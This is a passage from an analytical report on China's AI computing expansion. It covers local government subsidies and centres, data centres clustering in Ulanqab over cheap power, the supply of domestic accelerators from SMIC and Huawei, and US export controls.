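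Xuchang justified those numbers mainly by pointing to the growth of the national market. It hoped to attract Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, which were looking for cheap sites, though it noted that such customers were becoming stricter about costs. It planned services for hospitals, city administration and state-owned companies, so the city's own institutions might well be among the first users. China Mobile had agreed to cooperate and could either bring in customers or rent the rooms itself. The plan includes no signed contract with any customer, although all of the bond money had been raised by then.

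### Why officials build

The best direct evidence of local officials' motives comes from *Outlook Weekly*'s interviews in the Yangtze River Delta. Officials said they knew they should build according to their needs and means, but feared missing an opportunity or falling behind neighbouring cities, whose subsidies and centres kept growing. One manufacturing city with little demand for computing copied its neighbours' vouchers and could not give them all away. Another place built a large centre although local demand was less than a third of its capacity.

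Companies that develop AI models for a single industry tend to prefer computing with a short delay, so officials also see a nearby centre as a way to attract them. The magazine calls this practice "computing investment promotion". Local governments use cheap computing to attract these companies, much as they have often used cheap land to attract factories.

Official targets give some support to the view that installed capacity counts for a lot. In September 2025, Chongqing's big data bureau (重庆市大数据局) published a draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*. Its table of targets began with the capacity that the city could schedule, which was to rise from 30,000 PFLOPS in 2025 to 110,000 in 2027. The version that the Chongqing Municipal Government (2026) adopted on 15 June 2026 lowered the 2027 goal to 100,000 PFLOPS, or 100 EFLOPS.

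Chongqing also wants more than 10,000 companies to be using computing by 2027, and it set a goal of 100 applications that combine AI with other fields, down from 200 in the draft. Its capacity target does not depend entirely on local construction, because the city plans to use centres in Xinjiang. A city can set goals for use as well as size, but a development plan cannot show which goals matter when superiors judge an official.

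The commentary *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) argues that local governments are assessed on investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies care about card-hours, reliable clusters and the cost of producing tokens. On this account, Beijing wants computing that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and local officials turn that aim into something they can count, photograph and report. Empty racks are then a natural result of how officials are assessed.

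The argument is plausible and fits what officials told *Outlook Weekly*, but it is an inference, because 赛格大道 does not cite an appraisal form, a promotion decision or an official who describes being judged this way. The commentary in Caixin Global offers a related explanation, that local governments hope AI infrastructure will replace property as a source of growth and revenue. This is also an interpretation, although the fall in land sales makes the motive easy to understand.

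Some of the projects are large for the places that announced them. In July 2026, Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island (Chen, 2026, *Backlash vs boom*). The plan equals 2.6 percent of MIIT's 3.8-trillion-yuan national total, but it is still only an announcement. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre, with 15 EFLOPS of capacity.

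### Ways round central approval

The central government has tried to limit this competition. It sets conditions for centres that local governments and state firms want to build, and uses project approvals and technical standards to steer construction towards the national hubs. S&P Global (China) Ratings reports that in April 2026 the State Council's general office also called for higher-level review of government investment projects in certain regions and sectors to contain local debt.

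*Outlook Weekly* found two ways that local governments avoid these controls. In the first, the local government has a private company take the lead. The company builds part of the capacity and leases the rest, and it agrees to help bring other businesses to the area. The locality gets its centre without appearing as the investor. Such a project would presumably also escape the new review of government investment, though the magazine does not discuss this.

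In the second, a state-owned company buys servers and other equipment without formally building a computing centre, then offers the machines to small and medium-sized firms nearby. The head of a state firm in eastern China told the magazine that this avoids "window guidance", the informal instructions that Chinese regulators give to companies and officials. He added that the approach strains the firm's cash flow less and leaves the firm with GPUs as assets, while still helping the government attract investment.

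Both methods also change who carries the risk. A private builder may have to pay more to borrow than a province would, and its lenders have no claim on the public budget. A state firm that buys only servers avoids paying for a building, but it owns the part of a centre that loses value fastest. The magazine's account relies on anonymous interviews and gives no number of projects or amount of capacity, so it is good evidence that localities use these methods, but not of how much they have built with them.

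### Subsidies for building and subsidies for use

Suppose two cities each budget 2 million yuan to subsidise a computing centre. The first gives the money to the operator as a construction grant, which the operator keeps even if the machines stand idle. The second offers vouchers that cover 30 percent of customers' bills, so it will spend the full amount only once customers have rented about 6.7 million yuan of computing and paid about 4.7 million of that themselves. The vouchers give the operator a reason to look for customers, and the city spends nothing if there are none.

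Yuzhong's assessors consider revenue and the number of firms served when they set a grant, so an operator with customers may receive more. But the grant is paid only once, so it gives the operator no further reason to keep those customers. An electricity discount lasts longer and grows with the power a centre uses. Busy accelerators draw more power than idle ones, so the discount mostly rewards use, but it applies equally to work for paying customers and to the operator's own tests.

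Vouchers also have weaknesses. They may pay for computing that a company would have rented anyway. A government official told *Outlook Weekly* that some firms open a local branch mainly to collect the subsidy, and that others have taken public money and then collapsed, leaving few assets to recover. Yuzhong supports users only if they use certified public platforms, which makes claims easier to check but protects those platforms from cheaper competitors elsewhere.

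Vouchers also do little to help an operator with high fixed costs unless they bring in enough new business. The head of one local state firm told the magazine that his company had to build a centre because the government wanted cheap computing to attract businesses, and private operators would not supply it at that price. The subsidies went to the users, and his company could cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment. In effect, it was paying for the government's investment promotion.

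Debt should put more pressure on an operator than any of these subsidies, because interest is due whether or not anyone rents the machines. But the terms can reduce that pressure considerably. In Xuchang, the builder owed the bank from the beginning, but most of the bond principal was due more than a decade later, and the finance authorities backed the payments. Managers and officials who approve a centre on such terms may have left their posts before the largest payments are due.

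Several companies that spoke to *Outlook Weekly* wanted a different kind of help. Yao Feng is deputy general manager of a chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai in early 2026. He said that Shanghai's industry and its support for trial applications had mattered more than subsidies for computing. Local officials in the Delta similarly recommended that governments spend less on computing itself and more on creating opportunities to use it.

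## Why do data centres gather in places such as Ulanqab?

Many Chinese cities subsidise computing, but the largest new AI centres are going up in a few cold, windy places with cheap electricity. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is the leading example. It has about 1.6 million people and used to promote itself as China's potato capital. By the end of 2025 the city had signed 84 data centre projects with planned investment of more than 500 billion yuan, Caixin Global reports. By late October 2026 the totals for its main development zone were 109 projects and more than 700 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*.

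### How much of it is running

These totals cover all contracted projects, whatever their stage. In October the zone had 720,000 completed server racks, of which 460,000 were in operation. Chinese statistics usually count "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each. If these are standard racks, Ulanqab had about 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of completed capacity, including 1.15 GW in operation.

The city's electricity use supports that reading. Its computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025 and will use an estimated 9 billion in 2026, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*. The 2026 estimate equals an average load of about 1 GW. Running and planned centres total about 12.5 GW, so roughly a tenth of that capacity is in operation. Another 22 projects are under construction in the zone, with nearly 30,000 workers on site.

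Alibaba's cloud business opened its first data centre in Ulanqab in 2020 and now runs nearly half of the city's data centres, Caixin Global reports. Huawei and Apple also have centres there, according to Mint's *China's AI power play*.

The best independent evidence is Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which estimates from satellite images that the campus of VNET, a Chinese data centre operator, has 221 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. The equipment is probably Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with the computing power of about 123,000 H100s. The campus could reach 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027. At 16-bit precision, the current estimate comes to about 120 EFLOPS, nearly two-thirds of the 190 EFLOPS that Ulanqab reports for all its centres. The campus is unlikely to have so much of the city's computing, because it has only about a fifth of the running power. Epoch AI works partly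 from the cooling equipment, so it may have estimated what the buildings can hold rather than what VNET's customers have installed.

Two better-known projects are still mostly plans. Envision, which makes wind turbines and batteries, opened its Galaxy Campus on 6 August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million accelerators, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The company has not disclosed how much of the campus draws power, which chips it uses or who buys the computing, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Since the whole city uses about 1 GW on average, most of the planned capacity cannot be running yet.

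The AI developer DeepSeek is planning a 1 GW campus and expects to open part of it by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (relayed in The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*). DeepSeek itself has only advertised for a data centre engineer in Ulanqab.

### What cheaper electricity is worth

In *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, Chen Yangyuan reports that Wang Zhaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's centre in Ulanqab, calls the electricity price the most decisive factor. Electricity there costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kWh (about 5 US cents), which UDN puts at half to two-thirds of the price in the main eastern cities.

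A data centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kWh (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours). Each 0.1 yuan per kWh added to the electricity price raises its yearly bill by 87.6 million yuan.

| Location | Price (yuan per kWh) | Yearly bill (million yuan) | Extra cost over Ulanqab (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | 0.35 | 307 | – |
| Eastern city, lower estimate | 0.525 | 460 | 153 |
| Eastern city, higher estimate | 0.70 | 613 | 307 |

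The Ulanqab electricity bill is realistic. China Mobile's centre in nearby Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, according to a promotional release quoted by The Next Web. At the local price of about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would cover an average load of 92 MW.

Wang claims a larger saving of 5 billion yuan a year, which Caixin Global says is for a 1 GW centre. To save that much, the centre would need to pay 0.57 yuan per kWh less than in a rival city, which would have to charge about 0.9 yuan. The price gaps in the table would save a 1 GW centre between 1.5 and 3.1 billion yuan a year. Part of the advantage may also come from public money, if the reported electricity discounts apply.

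According to a local official cited in *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* (Yuan and Guo, 2026), electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs. That share can be so high only if operating costs exclude the chips. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of VNET's campus at $8.4 billion, or about 26 billion yuan per 100 MW. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs about 5 billion yuan a year, and the saving on electricity is worth 3 to 6 percent of that. The price of electricity therefore matters more to companies that rent out buildings and power than to those that buy the accelerators.

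### Wind, sun and the 80 percent rule

Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid and sometimes generates more wind and solar power than it can use. When the lines out of the region are full, grid operators have to switch off turbines and panels (curtailment). A data centre next to a wind farm can use some of that surplus. The 15th Five-Year Plan treats computing as a way to absorb surplus power and promotes "green direct connection", a private line from a power plant to its user (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

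Centrin Data, a data centre company, has such a connection in Ulanqab. It built 300 MW of wind and solar capacity, 45 MW of storage and a 16-kilometre line to its data centre. The company expects to use 848 million kWh a year from these sources, an average of 97 MW. A data centre of about 100 MW therefore needs roughly 300 MW of wind and solar capacity, and Centrin still relies on the public grid too.

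Regulation also pushes builders towards such places. New data centres in the region must get more than 80 percent of their yearly electricity from renewable sources, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. They can connect directly to these sources or buy green certificates, which let a company claim renewable power that someone else generated. Because the rule applies to the yearly total, a centre can meet it while using coal power on calm nights.

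That helps to explain why claims about Ulanqab's power supply conflict. Alibaba reports 90 percent green power for its centre there, while CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*, from a visit in November 2026, reports that fossil fuels are still the area's main source of power. Envision puts the wind and solar share of local generation at 67 percent. 赵 (2024), in *乌兰察布绿色算力引资超200亿 助力数字经济发展*, gives the same number as the maximum share of renewable power that computing centres could buy on the market, so Envision may have confused the two.

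Local planners say the area has sites for another 10 GW of wind and solar capacity, which could generate more than 30 billion kWh a year and cover future growth in demand. But this extra power would not cover much of the demand from projects companies have announced. At full load, the Envision and DeepSeek campuses alone would use about 26 billion kWh a year, on top of the 9 billion the city already uses.

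### Cool air, land and the distance to Beijing

Ulanqab's average temperature is 4.3°C, and VNET cools its machines with outside air for nearly ten months of the year. 赵 reports energy savings of 20 to 30 percent. Savings that large are only possible if cooling takes at least 20 to 30 percent of the power at the comparison site, which is more likely in an old centre than a new one. Hohhot's promotional release claims a smaller saving, a cut of over 20 percent in the cost of cooling. If cooling took a fifth of the power in the 100 MW centre, a 20 percent cut would save 4 MW, or about 12 million yuan a year, far less than the saving from the lower electricity price.

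Cooling with outside air also saves water in an area with frequent droughts. Data companies used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025, 0.33 percent of the city's consumption, and regional rules forbid them from using groundwater for cooling. Even if their water use doubles along with their electricity consumption, it will stay below 1 percent of the city's total.

The main benefit of land in Ulanqab is that companies have room to build very large sites quickly. Epoch AI's images show that VNET's first buildings each took roughly a year from land clearing to operation. The land is also so cheap that its price hardly matters. UA.News' *Ulanqab in China signs 109 computing center projects* reports that one farmer received just over 200,000 yuan for about 0.7 hectares. At that rate, compensation for the 73 hectares of VNET's planned cluster would be about 21 million yuan, less than a month's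 electricity for the 100 MW centre.

Ulanqab is cold, empty and windy, like other parts of China, but few of those places are as close to Beijing. It is 350 kilometres from the capital, and a signal takes about 4 milliseconds to get there and back, close to the physical minimum. According to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*, operators wanted to be near their users because shopping, payments and games needed fast responses. Alibaba's largest base used to be in Zhangjiakou, in the province next to Beijing. Proximity matters less for AI training, which tolerates some delay, and power supply matters more, because a rack of AI servers draws about 100 kilowatts, compared with 10 to 15 in a cloud centre.

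### What can move further west

In Hami, Xinjiang, green power costs about a third of the coastal industrial price, and a computing company's operating costs are more than 40 percent lower than in the east, according to China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026). But the network delay between Hami and Chongqing is about 50 milliseconds, above the 30-millisecond limit for uses such as autonomous driving and telemedicine. The two cities are roughly 1,900 kilometres apart, and light in a fibre could make the round trip in 19 milliseconds. Indirect routes and network equipment must therefore cause much of the delay, so better lines could reduce it. Hami also has too few trained staff for its machines, according to the head of its digital bureau.

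Training is the workload best suited to remote sites, provided that all the accelerators are in one place. Some inference can also move, since even a 50-millisecond delay makes little difference to a chatbot or to bulk image processing. During the 2026 Lunar New Year, a centre in Qingyang handled billions of image requests for the photo app Meitu. Online games, high-speed trading and vehicle control need computing nearby.

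Wang expects training to move west while inference moves east, closer to its users. Liu Wenqiang expects inference to dominate by 2030, so if both are right, remote centres would miss much of the growth. But China Daily reports that AI developers in eastern cities already send inference requests to the north-west, including some from customers overseas. The split between east and west will probably depend on how much delay each service can tolerate.

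More than half of China's planned data centre capacity is in the north and north-west, according to BloombergNEF research cited by The Star. BloombergNEF still ranks the Yangtze River Delta first for competitiveness, a measure that includes network connections as well as energy.

### What the host regions gain

Guizhou, in the south-west, became a data centre hub before Ulanqab did, and its experience has been mixed. In The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills*, residents of Guian New Area credit the centres with a main road, more trade and jobs close to home. The province's economy grew an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second slowest in the country. It also ranks near the bottom of Chinese provinces for debt relative to revenue.

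DSET, a Taiwanese research institute, concludes from the gap between growth and wages that data centres do little for local incomes. The comparison covers the whole provincial economy, so it cannot isolate the effect of data centres, and the debt ranking includes borrowing for every purpose. But the conclusion is plausible, because most of the money is spent on equipment made elsewhere and a finished centre needs few workers.

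Officials in Ulanqab estimate that data centres create about 100 jobs for every 100 mu (6.7 hectares). At that rate, VNET's planned cluster would create about 1,100. Related local businesses, from cabinet making to data labelling, employ just over 1,600 people, and some labellers earn 3,000 to 5,000 yuan a month. In 2025 the city's computing industry took in 6.8 billion yuan and paid 368 million in tax. Its revenue reached 5.68 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, according to HK01, which reported on Xi Jinping's visit to the zone that October.

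The building sites support far more people for now. Shopkeepers and restaurant owners say business is much better, but many of their customers are workers from other provinces who will leave when construction ends. Liu Huansuo, deputy director of the city's big data administration, worries that Ulanqab could become little more than a "landlord" of server rooms. The city wants to attract companies that sell AI services and plans to become a "Token Capital" by 2028, but it has little of the talent those companies look for.

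### Electricity when chips are scarce

Cheap power helps China to use weaker chips. Huawei and others link large numbers of domestic accelerators to approach the performance of Nvidia's systems, which uses much more electricity. By Epoch AI's estimates, VNET's campus needs about 1.8 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. That power costs about 5,500 yuan a year at Ulanqab's price, compared with a capital cost of about 460,000 yuan for the same computing. Even if a Chinese chip needed twice as much power, the extra electricity would add only about 1 percent of the capital cost each year.

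The supply of power matters more than its price. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that American data centres could be short of 44 GW over three years, according to Mint. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare generating capacity by 2030. But power is tight in parts of China too, and connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it, so the spare capacity is most useful to centres that can locate near it.

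But China cannot use most of that surplus for AI. BloombergNEF expects all of the country's data centres to use 329 billion kWh in 2030, an average of about 38 GW, or less than a tenth of the spare capacity that Goldman Sachs forecasts. Caixin Global forecasts 700 billion kWh, which is still only 80 GW. The spare electricity lets Chinese companies switch on whatever accelerators they can get, and run inefficient ones at little extra cost, but more wind farms will not increase computing where companies cannot get enough accelerators.

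## Can Chinese chipmakers fill the centres?

Chinese chipmakers cannot yet supply enough accelerators for the centres under construction. According to Jiemian News, Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips fell far short of domestic demand. By early December, some customers who had recently ordered its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, faced a wait of about a year, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). But output is rising fast. China will probably make between 2 and 3 million accelerators in 2026, and if output then grows by about 30 percent a year, it would roughly keep pace with the government's 2030 capacity target.

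### From wafer to working server

Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon design accelerators to sell, while Alibaba and Baidu design them largely for their own clouds. A foundry prints the circuits on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and cuts it into chips called dies. For advanced chips made in China, the foundry is usually SMIC. SMIC's most advanced process with stable quality is N+2, according to TrendForce. N+2 is roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometre technology that leading foreign foundries introduced in 2018.

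SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that other foundries use for their finest circuits, so it repeats more steps on older equipment. It makes a Huawei phone processor with a newer process, N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes from a teardown that N+3 would produce too few working chips at the much larger size data centres need.

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall evenly across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, combines two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 combines two of about 400. The commentary *有钱也买不到？* (佳明, 2026) puts the 910C's yield at 40 percent in early 2025. If that figure applies to each die and the defect rate stays the same, the Ascend 950's smaller dies would have a much higher yield.

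| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Share that work | 40% | 58% |
| Working dies per wafer | 32 | 82 |
| Two-die accelerators per wafer | 16 | 41 |

Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The 910C uses 128 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei long depended on foreign suppliers for it. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted HBM exports through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

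Huawei now uses memory of its own design. A version it will present at a chip conference in 2027 has a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as the HBM4 standard, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). Huawei bonds whole wafers together in a stack of five, which requires very precise alignment and prevents it from removing bad dies before stacking. If 90 percent of the dies in each layer work, only 59 percent of the finished stacks will.

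A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and memory on a common base. Server makers such as Inspur and Sugon add ordinary processors, power and cooling, and connect the cards. The last step is adapting the software, since most AI programs were written for Nvidia's chips. This work can matter as much as a new generation of hardware. DeepSeek rewrote its inference software for the 950DT and raised each card's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

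### The tightest step has changed

| Period | Tightest step | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2024 | Working dies | Many 910C dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, and SMIC began to increase Ascend output only in late 2024 |
| 2025 | HBM, then wafers | Huawei still depended on foreign memory, and SMIC's capacity was small |
| 2026 | HBM for Huawei, wafers for its rivals | Memory costs drove up card prices, while Cambricon needed a larger share of SMIC's output |
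| 2027 | Probably HBM | The Ascend 960DT needs twice as much memory as the 950DT |

*China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (Tom's Hardware, September 2025) named both memory and factory capacity as bottlenecks. Prices suggest that memory became the more pressing one for Huawei. Reuters reported that quotes for the 950DT had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months, and that the cheaper 950PR had gone from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, mainly because memory cost more.

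Some evidence points to factory capacity rather than memory as the constraint. Yu Chengdong, another senior Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced chip factories cannot meet demand for both phones and AI. Huawei needs SMIC for both and can decide how to divide its own allocation, but smaller designers have less choice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon can reach that target only if its yields improve and SMIC moves capacity away from other important customers.

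### Slower chips with fast memory

Huawei's roadmap gives the speed and memory bandwidth of each of its chips, which the table compares with those of Nvidia's chips. Speeds are at 8-bit precision. The H200's figures come from Nvidia's specifications, and the others come mainly from *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), TecnoAndroid and Epoch AI.

| Chip | Available | Peak speed (PFLOPS, 8-bit) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
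|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950PR | 2026 | About 1 | 1.6 |
| Huawei 950DT | 2026 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Huawei 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei 980 | 2029 (planned) | 7.2 | 38.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | About 2 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 22 |

The 950DT has half of the B200's memory bandwidth but only 23 percent of its speed, which makes it better suited to generating text than to training. The planned 980 would arrive three years after Rubin, with more memory bandwidth but only 41 percent of the speed.

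DeepSeek's measurements are more useful than either maker's peak figures because they come from machines that serve real customers. Huawei's 950DT processed users' prompts at 26,030 tokens a second, compared with 77,740 on an Nvidia Blackwell card. When generating answers, it managed about 30 percent of the Blackwell card's output at a similar response time. Its inference performance is slightly above that of Nvidia's H200. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei and has reason to present its chips well, but it uses both brands, and its results still put the 950DT far behind Blackwell.

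The other designers are much smaller. Cambricon's revenue was 4.6 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, several times that of other Chinese AI chip start-ups. But TrendForce reported that volume production of its next accelerator, the Siyuan 690, could slip to the second half of 2026. Alibaba has more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu chips in its public cloud, according to 赛格大道. Baidu plans to list its Kunlun chip business separately, and Hygon sells accelerators alongside its server processors. According to the same commentary, Huawei has about 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon has 11 percent, leaving the rest to a dozen or more companies.

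### What it costs to link weaker chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 is a "supernode" that joins 384 of its 910C accelerators with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 joins 72. According to 佳明, who partly cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Huawei system delivers 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing and has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, but reportedly uses about four times as much power.

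Those ratios mean that a buyer needs roughly three 910Cs to replace one Nvidia accelerator, and that each calculation takes about 2.4 times as much electricity. Power in Inner Mongolia is cheap enough to make the extra electricity affordable. The number of chips required is a bigger problem, because China is short of them.

The newer Atlas 950 can join up to 8,192 cards, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Huawei claimed it has 6.7 times the computing power of a planned Nvidia system, with about 57 times as many accelerators. By late 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes based on the 910C. Supernodes with the 950DT, a chip it intends for training, were still in testing, and Xu expected volume deliveries around the end of the year.

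More parts also mean more failures. If each accelerator, together with its links, failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 30,000 would have a failure about every 90 minutes, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. A training job normally has to restart from its last saved state after a failure, unless the software can work around the fault. Real failure rates may be higher or lower, but to match a smaller Nvidia cluster, a larger Chinese one must have more reliable parts or recover from faults faster.

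### Did China make 2.6 million chips in 2026?

赛格大道 claims that SMIC's N+2 lines can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 and that Chinese customers want at least 4.2 million. The commentary gives no source for either figure. Its production estimate assumes 70,000 wafers a month, or 840,000 a year. That is only three chips per wafer, when even the large 910C should yield about 16.

Estimates of wafer capacity also conflict. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), Nikkei's sources put Chinese output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers. The report gives no period, but the industry normally counts wafers by the month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the capacity of SMIC alone much higher. The last column below shows how many 910Cs SMIC could make if half the wafers went to AI.

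| Source | Wafers a month | 910Cs a year from half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Under 20,000 | Under 1.9 million |
| SemiAnalysis, forecast for 2026 | 60,000 | 5.8 million |
| 赛格大道, 2026 | 70,000 | 6.7 million |

A total of 2.6 million therefore fits Nikkei's figure best. If either of the higher figures is right, memory, packaging or a much lower yield must be limiting production. SemiAnalysis argues that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. It says these would yield millions of dies a month, while Tom's Hardware says several million chips a year. The yearly figure must be the correct one for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million of its dies before any defects.

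Company targets support a total in the same range. Huawei aims to ship 1.5 to 2 million chips in 2026, 佳明 reports, and Cambricon's target would add half a million. Sources sometimes count dies as chips. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so Huawei's real number could be half as large. Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* gives a total almost twice as high. It says that China shipped about 4 million in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 2.7 million accelerators of all brands in 2024 unless the 4 million includes many small inference chips.

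Official capacity figures provide another rough check. The 950DT should reach about 0.5 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, half its 8-bit speed, so 2.6 million of them would provide about 1,340 EFLOPS. China reported that its computing capacity grew by about 1,540 EFLOPS in the year to September 2026. The two figures cover different months, and the official one includes foreign chips, but they are at least compatible.

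The supply estimate of 2.6 million chips is thus reasonable, although the method behind it is faulty. The demand estimate of 4.2 million is weaker, because demand depends on price and customers in a shortage often place the same order with several suppliers. Long waits and rising prices show that buyers want more chips than they can get, but they don't show that the shortfall is 1.6 million.

### How much more in 2027 and 2028?

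Investors hope for a far larger increase. Zhao Xi, investment director at Yinghao Asset Management, said the market expects that Huawei's monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960, now in the tens of thousands, could pass 100,000 and perhaps reach several times that. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported his comments on 1 December to explain a jump in chip-related shares. Zhao gave no date for the increase, and the figure does not come from Huawei.

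The lower number is plausible. Huawei's 2026 target for the 950PR alone is 750,000, an average of more than 60,000 a month, and 100,000 chips of the 950's size would need only about 2,400 wafers a month at the yield calculated above. The higher number has little support. DeepSeek plans to buy at least 160,000 of the 950DT for its Inner Mongolia campus, and Bloomberg's sources, relayed by CBINEWS, said that delivery could take more than a year. Huawei would be unlikely to need that long if it were about to make several hundred thousand chips a month.

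SMIC's revenue rose 36 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to a record $3 billion, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). The company attributed part of its growth in China to "AI supporting chips", which could include power and networking components as well as accelerators. Nikkei's sources described a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, and some mentioned another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

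The following paths all start from 2.6 million accelerators in 2026.

| Assumption | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or yields prevent any growth | 2.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Output grows by 30 percent a year | 3.4 million | 4.4 million |
| China meets the wafer goal in two years, and memory and packaging keep up | 5.8 million | 13 million |

The middle path is the most likely. Digital Citizen reports a similar growth rate for the industry, and SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2027, to 80,000 wafers a month. If all 3.4 million chips matched the 950DT, they would provide about 1,750 EFLOPS, just above the 1,700 a year that the 2030 target requires. Many will be slower, and some will replace older machines.

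New chips should add less computing capacity than their rated speeds suggest. Huawei has brought the 960DT forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026), and the chip is meant to be twice as fast as the 950DT. But if SMIC has to make it on the same process as the 950DT, most of the added speed must come from using more silicon per chip. Huawei would then get fewer chips from each wafer, so total computing capacity would grow much less than the speed of each chip.

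### How Beijing steers buyers

Beijing's strongest tool is its control over imports. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), it approves purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, and most of each company's US allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November.

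Projects that receive state money also face the domestic-only guidance that Reuters reported in 2025. The 80 percent local share in the draft plan of June 2026 looks looser, but it would cover "technology such as AI chips", which may include networking and other equipment. Capacity's *China plans $295bn state-directed AI buildout* (2026) reports that the plan's 2 trillion yuan excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, so the quota might not apply to them.

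The state telecom operators turn these preferences into orders. China Mobile's two tenders for supernodes cover more than 72,600 cards at about 30 billion yuan, and China Telecom has set a price ceiling of 25.8 billion yuan for a single purchase, according to *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (中财网, 2026). China Mobile's tenders work out to about 410,000 yuan per card, including its share of the rest of the machine, which is roughly five times the price of a 950PR card alone. The tenders may specify more expensive chips, but much of the money clearly goes to memory, links and servers. Guangdong province also encourages buyers to prioritise domestic chips.

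The national chip fund supports supply by buying stakes in companies, but it does not oblige anyone to buy their chips. The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors set up its third phase in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two phases combined. At the end of that year, the third phase committed about 164 billion yuan to two investment vehicles. In 2025 one of the vehicles agreed to put up to 450 million yuan into a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech that makes wafer-bonding equipment. The sum is small, but Huawei's new memory depends on wafer bonding.

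### US export controls in December 2026

American rules now cover five ways in which a Chinese company could obtain advanced computing.

| Route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's H200 or similar chips | BIS reviews each application, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Buy Blackwell or newer chips | Washington has not agreed to sales |
| Rent chips in another country | The data centre needs a licence above a set amount of computing |
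| Bring chips in through Southeast Asia | Exporters need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
| Have a foreign foundry make a Chinese design | The foundry must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence |

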